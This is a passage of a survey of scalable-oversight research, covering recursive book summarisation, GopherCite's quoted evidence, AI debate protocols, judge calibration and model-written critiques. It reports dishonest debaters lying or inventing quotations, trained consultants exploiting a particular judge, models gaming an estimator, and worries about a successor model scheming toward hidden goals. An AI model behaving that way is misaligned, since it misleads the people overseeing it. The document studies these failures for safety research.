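Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to a much larger task. Their labellers took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks that replaced this work. The OpenAI system worked as follows:

1. A program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 passages in an average book.
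2. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the combined text.
4. The program and model repeated this with the new summaries until a single summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining.

People supervised each level separately. Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model scored highly. Training started with the opening passages and moved to the next level once those summaries looked reasonable, since poor summaries would have been poor input for that level.

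The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. The labellers gave some human summaries the same scores, but rated human summaries much higher on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

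Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried over into higher ones. More training at the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

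"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. Amplification involves both dividing a task and combining the answers, but here a program did all the dividing, mostly by length, and the model learned only to summarise. The results therefore support the claim that people can train a model to combine partial answers when the division is obvious. They provide no evidence that a model or a person can find a good way to divide a harder task. The team also left out the step in which a single model learns to do the whole task directly.

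Splitting books by length also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. In amplification, H could have asked another copy of X for the context, but the book system had no way to do this.

The labellers had a similar handicap, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. A labeller who read about a marriage proposal in those summaries would have had no reason to object when the next summary repeated it. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when necessary, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the change would have complicated the work. The final ratings came from people who had read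 the books, so they measure how good the summaries were but not whether someone who hadn't read the book could have told a good summary from a bad one.

### Why summarisation was not a closed task

Irving told Filan in 2022 that he and his colleagues had chosen summarisation for their early language work at OpenAI because an article seemed to contain everything needed to write or judge its summary. Further work changed his mind. A good summary may explain jargon that the article never defines, and many of the summaries in one dataset converted amounts of money into another currency, using rates their writers had looked up elsewhere.

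This problem differs from the misread proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that can read the whole chapter has the information to avoid that mistake, but a model can't find an exchange rate in an article that doesn't include one. A judge who has only the article can't check the conversion either.

The discovery affected what Irving's group at DeepMind built next. Decomposing a book ends in passages that a judge can read, but decomposing an open question often ends in facts about the world. The group therefore built GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from sources it has looked up. Irving also wanted people to be able to ask anything, because he expected a more natural setting to expose practical problems that a restricted task would not.

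### When the parts are still hard to judge

Citations settle a dispute only if people can agree on what the evidence means. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that people will be able to agree on this for some of the research developers hope to delegate to AI systems. Irving is one of the four researchers, all at the UK's AI Security Institute.

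Under one plan, AI agents would do the research needed to decide whether a more capable successor is safe to use. Someone would have to turn many findings into an estimate of the chance that the successor is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about the successor. Experts could disagree about this or share a mistaken view. Debate and amplification assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but there may be nobody who can judge this one.

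Science often corrects such mistakes later. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't count on this for AI safety, because they might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much experimental work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and expects more trouble with conceptual work, which people can do little to evaluate except think about it.

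Bowkis and colleagues also give the main reply to their own argument, which is that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if no part is easy. They regard it as an open question how far this is true of safety research.

The condition is reasonable but may not be sufficient. Suppose a judge answers a whole question correctly 70% of the time, and would judge each of five parts correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the verdict wrong, the judge reaches the right verdict only 59% of the time (0.9^5), which is worse than answering the whole question directly, even though each part is easier. Decomposition was more favourable for GPT-3's arithmetic, because its errors accumulated across steps but its direct answers were far worse. A test of decomposition should therefore compare the final verdict with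 the judge's unaided attempt, using as many steps as the real task requires.

Correct judgments of the parts can also lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, ten papers might each suggest that the successor is safe, with a 20% chance that any given paper is misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten are misleading whenever the same doubtful assumption is false, they mislead in one case out of five. Debate does not handle this well because it treats a claim as a deductive argument in which true steps guarantee the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues propose developing protocols that account for these connections and testing them in experiments much like sandwiching.

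## Citation as a building block for debate

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built from Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick and colleagues intended this kind of citation as a sub-task for larger systems, such as debate.

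### Why a debate needs quotations

Irving compares an argument to a tree whose leaves are facts the judge can check. Common knowledge supplies only a limited number of these facts, and each quotation the judge can check adds another. For example, when asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, GopherCite answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats, which says that they descend from a wild ibex in that region. A judge who knows nothing about goats could check the answer by reading one sentence.

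Quotations also keep the evidence short. Irving told Filan that a model might reach a conclusion after analysing 100 terabytes of data, far more than anyone could review. The model would have to show a person the small part that most affects whether they agree.

He had a third use in mind. Instructions for human raters grow too long for anyone to memorise as researchers add difficult cases. A model that can quote could remind a rater of the passage that applies to the answer being rated.

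### How GopherCite works

GopherCite handles a question in five steps:

1. It sends the question to Google Search and downloads the top results.
2. The language model reads these pages one at a time and writes many candidate responses, 64 in one of the main tests. Each contains an answer, the title of the page and a quotation.
3. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears word for word on the page.
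4. A second model, called the reward model, scores the candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest score.
5. If that score is below a chosen threshold, the system replies "I don't know" instead.

No good collection of answers in this format existed, so the team showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands more. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and Gopher learned to imitate about 5,000 of them. As with the book summaries, the team then trained a reward model on people's preferences, using about 33,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning trained Gopher to score highly on this model. The team repeated the cycle six times, collecting new ratings each time.

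Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer is a reasonable reply to the question. A supported answer comes with a quotation that is enough on its own to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. The team gave the reward model the quotation but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters.

The team tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and 121 questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported.

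| Response | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by imitation, first response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Model trained by reinforcement, first response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Model trained by imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Model trained by reinforcement, best of 64 (NaturalQuestions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answers and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | not available |

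Most of the improvement came from choosing among many candidates. When the system skipped about a third of the questions, the best scores rose to about 90% on NaturalQuestions and 80% on ELI5.

### Supported answers can be false

The raters had no answer key and judged mainly from the quotation, so these percentages do not measure how many answers were true. The team's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), nevertheless reports that the system answered factual questions "correctly" about 80% of the time.

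Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative when they compared the same answers with reference answers.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although they were instructed not to if they knew an answer was false. Their comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true.

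Better instructions might fix that, but a more basic problem is that requiring a system to always supply a quotation favors false answers that somebody has written down. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the false answer is easier to support with a quotation than the true one. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the 10% myth.

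TruthfulQA is designed to find such cases, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. When Filan asked how often supported answers on the two main tests were false, Irving thought it was "quite infrequent" but had no estimate.

### One quotation was never meant to be enough

Filan also worried that GopherCite writes its answer first and then looks for a quotation to support it, which might teach it to find convincing evidence for whatever it has already said. Irving replied that the model reads the page before answering, so people at least know which document it used. He thought that whether the quotation is the real reason for the answer was a question for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

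His main reply was that "there's no sense in which one quote is enough". The team had studied single quotations to isolate that ability. It planned to add more quotations later, along with an opponent who could respond with different ones.

An opponent would help with some of the weaknesses that Menick and colleagues list. A model might cite a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it, and an opponent could quote the failed replications. A short quotation cannot prove that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but a judge might believe it if a motivated opponent cannot name one. Other claims would remain difficult to judge. For example, a few quotations from either side cannot settle whether fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

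The claim that Red Bull gives you wings would also be hard to refute in a debate if debaters could only quote, because the honest debater would have the same trouble finding a page that denies it. Menick and colleagues suggest letting models argue from common sense as well.

### The check that later experiments used

Later debate experiments used a simpler tool. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge could not see. They could put any text between quotation tags, and a program checked whether the same text appeared in the story and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Anthropic's 2023 experiments, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used the same kind of check. In the human debates of *Debate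 Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, exact excerpts were highlighted in yellow.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote and less accurate when they could also argue. It was least accurate when they could argue but not quote, because a debater defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. In the first of the 2022 experiments with human judges, quotations also helped and arguments added nothing. Both sets of judges saw quotations chosen for each side, so the results support Irving's plan for opposing quotations more than GopherCite's use of a single quotation.

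The check shows only that the quoted words are in the story. In one debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the question was why a family was travelling together. One debater said they were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets and quoted a character's hope of having many children there. The other said they were travelling to make money and quoted the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. The judge still had to work out how each quote related to the question.

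Some model judges also failed to follow the rule. Khan and colleagues found that they sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction not to.

### Was the trained skill needed?

None of these debaters had anything like GopherCite's citation training. Khan and colleagues mostly prompted commercial models. In 2022, prompting had not been enough. When Gopher was prompted with a few examples and wrote its own quotations, raters found only 20.7% of its ELI5 responses plausible and supported, compared with 66.9% for the best version of GopherCite. By 2024, general improvements in language models seem to have supplied much of the skill that DeepMind had to train separately.

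Choosing the right quotation still mattered. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Often that debater never used a line in the story that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26% of the debates judged wrongly, quotations could not easily show the correct answer. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to invent quotations.

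Training for debate may improve citation without separate work on it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, with no bonus for quoting, yet the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the initial version. The initial version had already learned from debate transcripts that contained quotations, so reinforcement strengthened an existing habit. The increase also does not necessarily mean that the quotations were better.

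Consultants, by contrast, ended up quoting 70% less, although this result was barely significant. It may not hold for people, since human consultants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* quoted slightly more new text per round than human debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggested that judges had little reason to trust an unopposed consultant's claims, so the consultant had to provide more evidence.

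Debates about a hidden story therefore required the check but not a model trained specifically to cite. But in these experiments, researchers gave the debaters the right document, whereas GopherCite had to use whatever its search returned, including unreliable pages. Debaters arguing about an open question would face the same difficulty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) came closer to Irving's plan. Its debaters argued about factual claims using a set of reference sources, and were prompted to identify which sources could counter the opponent.

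Some debates don't need citation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used a quotation checker only on the three of their nine tasks that had a hidden article. On those three, judges did better with a debate than on their own. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate helped weaker judges only a little or not at all. This difference may not show that citation improves debate, because quotations from a hidden article can help the judge even if the debate itself is poor.

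The 2026 training run by Wells and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues describe as a test of mathematical reasoning, also didn't need quotable sources, because a judge can check a step in a calculation without looking anything up. Debaters therefore need to be able to cite sources before they can debate facts about the world, but researchers could train and test them on mathematics without waiting for that ability.

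### Citation accuracy in current systems

Several recent studies have measured how well widely used AI systems search the web and cite sources. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public systems and found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% in three AI search engines. Results varied widely for "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Only 12.5% of the statements in GPT-5's reports were unsupported, while Gemini's reports had a citation accuracy of 40.3%.

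In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked more than 53,000 web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Most of these probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

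A simple check nearly solved this problem, much as text matching had exposed invented quotations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and let them correct their citations. The share of dead links fell from 4.9–16% to below 1%. The tool helped less with the smaller GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing addresses that had already failed the check.

A cited page may not support the claim even when the link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

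As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. If so, that is a serious problem for debates about hard questions, where the evidence is likely to be scattered across many sources.

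The study's method may understate the models' accuracy. The grader was an AI model that counted uncertain cases as failures, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments. The program that matched claims to sources also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences may have been checked against sources that weren't cited for them.

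These results do not show that citation has become worse since GopherCite's 80%, because GopherCite gave one short answer with one quotation, chosen from 64 attempts, while the newer systems wrote whole reports and cited entire pages. The newer systems also had no opponent who could open the cited page and quote the line that contradicts them. An opponent might catch many of the unsupported claims, but it would rely on the same unreliable citation skill.

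## Calibrated judgment in reward models and judges

Even when every quotation is accurate, the judge has to decide how strongly the quotations support an answer. In many debate experiments the judge states this as a probability, which often becomes the debater's reward in training. If a judge gives 95% to claims that are true only 70% of the time, debaters earn high rewards for weak arguments.

A protocol needs calibration for two other reasons. Irving told Filan that answers from people are "precious and expensive", so a system should ask only the questions it will learn most from. A deployed system should also decline to answer when it isn't confident, as GopherCite did when its best candidate answer scored too low.

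### Two ways to score a probability

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, such as all those between 80% and 90%. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

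The Brier score is the average of a penalty calculated separately for each prediction, so lower is better. If the judge gives a statement probability p of being true, the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. One judge gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct. Another gives half the answers 90% and the other half 10%, and those figures match how often the answers are correct. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but the first can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones and would reward them equally. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), is 0.5² = 0.25 for the first judge and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the second, where lower is better.

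| Judge | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, and is right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.09 |
| Says 99% or 1%, and is right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.098 |

If a statement has a chance q of being true given what the judge knows, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A judge therefore does best by stating q honestly, and can lower the remaining penalty only by learning more. But the Brier score barely penalizes the overconfidence in the last row of the table. The logarithmic score, which the 2023 human debates used, is stricter. Its average penalty rises from 0.33 to 0.47 when the judge says 99% instead of 90%.

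### Uncertainty that more data could remove

To decide what to ask people, a model needs a calibrated probability and a way to tell whether more information would reduce its uncertainty. Irving illustrated this with a coin. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%, and no practical amount of study will change that. After the toss, with the coin hidden in a closed hand, the chance is still 50%, but opening the hand reveals the result. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. If people disagree about a summary because their tastes differ, the model learns little from asking one more person, so it should save its questions for epistemic uncertainty.

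Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to separate the two. They trained groups of reward models, called ensembles, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, using small relatives of Gopher with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member of an ensemble began as a copy of the same language model with a new random final layer, and learned from a different random half of the comparisons. The researchers treated disagreement among the members about a pair of summaries as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

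The overall predictions were well calibrated, and larger models and more data improved them. However, the 417-million-parameter model matched the human labels only about 62% of the time on new Reddit posts, so most of its calibrated probabilities must have been fairly close to 50%.

The researchers then used this model to choose 4,096 comparisons for its own training, each time picking the one out of 16 that looked most informative. They tried picking the pair about which the model was least confident, the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the pair selected by following a randomly chosen ensemble member. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random.

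To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset. They knew the exact probability behind each of these labels, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair and check whether its members disagreed more when the error was larger. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 for ensembles of three and at most 0.36 for ensembles of 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

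Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one language model. Training several language models from scratch might fix this, but it would take a lot of compute and memory. DeepMind had only one copy of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that took months to train. By Irving's figures, even ten versions with only a fifth of the parameters retrained would need about 280 gigabytes of memory for those parameters alone. He was not sure that similarity fully explained the results. The study also covered only summaries, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat.

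Irving called the work "a partial negative result". These models estimated their total uncertainty well, which a system can use if it only has to decide whether to answer now. But they could not reliably identify which questions were worth asking a person, and the calibration error did not reveal this failure.

### A calibrated judge for debate

Judges are especially prone to overconfidence when they hear only one side. Michael reported in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that human judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. He also said the AI judge in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A protocol can therefore look better than consultancy simply because the judge trusts the consultant too much.

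Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a judge before they trained any debaters for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with GPT-4-Turbo, which sided with the consultant 72% of the time and was overconfident when asked for a probability. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, though about 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. The new judge was more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts held back from training. Its probabilities were better when they were taken from its likelihood of naming each debater as the winner than from the confidence it wrote down.

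The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. After learning from existing transcripts, they trained with a form of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs:

1. The debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech to the end.
3. Each speech's score, C, is the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the debates that include the speech.
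4. The debater learns how strongly to prefer one speech over the other from the difference between their scores.

The usual version of the method uses only which speech won. Here the target preference for speech 0 over speech 1 was σ(7(C₀ − C₁)), where C₀ and C₁ are the speeches' scores and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give only about 52%, so the debater learns little from a trivial difference. Debaters trained this way won more often than debaters trained with the usual version, so the judge's confidence contained useful information beyond its verdicts.

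As training went on, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for helping the judge find the truth. Consultants also became more convincing. The judge accepted their side about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to see where debate's advantage came from. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

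| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, which is right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap disappears once the judge has read both sides, even if neither side answers the other. Averaging two separate verdicts may help partly because it cancels a judge's tendency to score everything too high or too low. If so, the judge was still somewhat miscalibrated after training.

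The consultancy results also suggest that calibration on one set of speakers did not fully carry over to another. The judge had learned from transcripts by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and at first it accepted the new consultant's side only 36% of the time, when 50% would have been right. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that the new consultant was less skilled or that its style was unfamiliar to the judge.

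Training also taught the consultants to exploit this particular judge. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the versions of the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge had, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51.

The study shows that a small amount of training on existing human verdicts could fix the judge's most obvious fault. The researchers did not train any debaters against an uncalibrated judge, so the study does not show how much the judge's calibration contributed.

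### Probabilities instead of a search for the flaw

In these experiments, only the judge needed to be calibrated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also requires one of the debaters to be calibrated. The aim is to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can find.

The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator, Bob, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's first reward is larger if Bob thinks her answer is likely. The debate then proceeds in rounds:

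1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the difference, multiplied by the weight of the round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
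5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob was about it. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. In the original form of debate, Bob had to name the false one and would have been right one time in ten. Now he can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more subclaims, his next estimate is off by about one point. Alice can't gain much from errors this small. Similarly, a programmer reviewing code often can't point to the bug but can say that the code looks doubtful and ask for more tests.

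If Alice is honest and Bob isn't, Bob's probabilities must eventually either change to fit the truth or conflict with the person's final verdict. Later rounds carry more weight, so Alice then gains more than all she had lost before.

The proof that Bob can defend himself has practical limits. It shows that Bob has a suitable strategy against any fixed strategy of Alice's, but the procedure for constructing it requires the right answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on Bob's computing effort also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant, and they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he can adapt to her latest strategy.

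Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. Irving said in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, that the guarantee would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

### Stable arguments

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε.

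For example, Alice might argue that most published studies find a drug effective, because two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong. If these are chosen at random from the favourable studies, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. A proof with 99 essential steps is much less stable. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1/99 chance of error but the proof always fails, so ρ is 99.

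The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol doesn't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one.

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She argued that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof, and that the protocol does not solve her original examples. Irving agreed that the problem was still open. The researchers later corrected the definition of stability after three new collaborators found an error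 in the main theorem. The corrected version allows a long proof in principle, but her objection still matters because the resources required rise so steeply with ρ.

One way around this is to treat mathematics separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for claims supported by many pieces of imperfect evidence.

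### Training an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested none of this on language models. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to in *When Debate Fails*, using two copies of Llama 3.2 1B. The copies debated answers to QuALITY reading questions, and larger commercial models decided which subclaims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score on those subclaims and trained the prover by reinforcement learning, updating the prover once for every five estimator updates.

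Guan and Hou report that the method consistently failed. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into behaviour that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training does not necessarily lead to honesty, even in a game where honesty is the best strategy.

The conclusion is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. In the runs without training, some debates appeared to earn a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had not produced a valid probability. We can learn little about how a capable model would behave from one that sometimes can't follow the format. Still, the estimator failed even though it learned from the right answers to the subclaims, which a real supervisor would not have.

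Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without training the model to state it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sampling several answers, or having both debaters read an argument step by step and comparing how likely each is to call a step true. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes similar methods that split an output into claims and score each one. A single score for a whole answer is often too coarse, and the probability of one token is too fine to be meaningful. These methods could supply Bob's estimates, but his opponent would look for cases where they fail.

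### A protocol without estimates

By October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* had removed the need for Bob to estimate whether subclaims are true. Its protocol covers the same class of problems as the earlier one, with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or he can pick a subclaim for the next round. A person judges the final subclaim.

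Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim and that a majority would be enough. Bob picks at random one of the papers she counts as support. If the majority is really against her, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a paper that doesn't support her. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and the rules let him reject the argument instead.

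For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates how often to pick each subclaim from how much the conclusion depends on it. His chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds (d = 3) and ρ = 4, the chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If Alice lists 99 papers or subclaims in each round, checking everything would take almost a million judgments.

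The guarantee is also stronger because it applies to every question rather than on average, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob no longer needs to adapt to Alice's strategy, which should make training easier. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it relies only on querying human judgments, without other information about how people reach them.

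These changes altered which skills researchers would need to build. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) had already removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing power, but its debaters had to write out the whole argument in steps a person can check.

| Protocol | What the first debater must do | What the second debater must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Break the answer into subclaims | Find a false subclaim |
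| Doubly-efficient debate, 2024 | Write out the whole argument | Find a flaw in it |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Find a stable argument and say where the estimates are wrong | Give estimates that the first debater can't improve on |
| Sensitivity-based debate, 2026 | Find a stable argument | Work out how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim |

A team that started training estimators in 2025 would therefore have spent over a year on a skill that the next protocol didn't need. Training the judge was a safer choice, because in practice every version depends on somebody's final verdict, which the proofs assume is correct.

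Finding stable arguments is a newer requirement that earlier decomposition experiments did not test. Ought's 2020 procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed, which makes an argument as sensitive to error as possible. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau proposed a test that would need no training. Debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge could not see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

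## Critique and the measures that predict whether it helps a judge

The smallest possible debate contains a single objection, so researchers can build one without solving the problems of long arguments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write such critiques. They also proposed a way to estimate how useful a model's critiques would be for training without first training on them.

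### Critiques of summaries

The models summarised what a passage contained about a chosen topic. One passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary of the setting mentioned only a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game.

Paid labellers supplied examples of five tasks: writing a summary, judging whether a summary had a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether a critique was helpful, and rewriting the summary to fix the flaw. A single model learned to imitate all of these, so that any knowledge available for writing summaries would also be available for critiquing them. The training did not include reinforcement learning.

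In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers.

A list of suggestions might persuade people to accept bad objections. To check this, the team had some labellers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The labellers who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

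This is good evidence that critiques can help people, but the task was fairly easy. Labellers needed ten minutes at most and could read the passage themselves. Many of the additional flaws were also minor.

### Three abilities and the gaps between them

The experiment did not show whether the critic could have pointed out more than it did. To estimate that, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and writing critiques that let a person see what is wrong (C).

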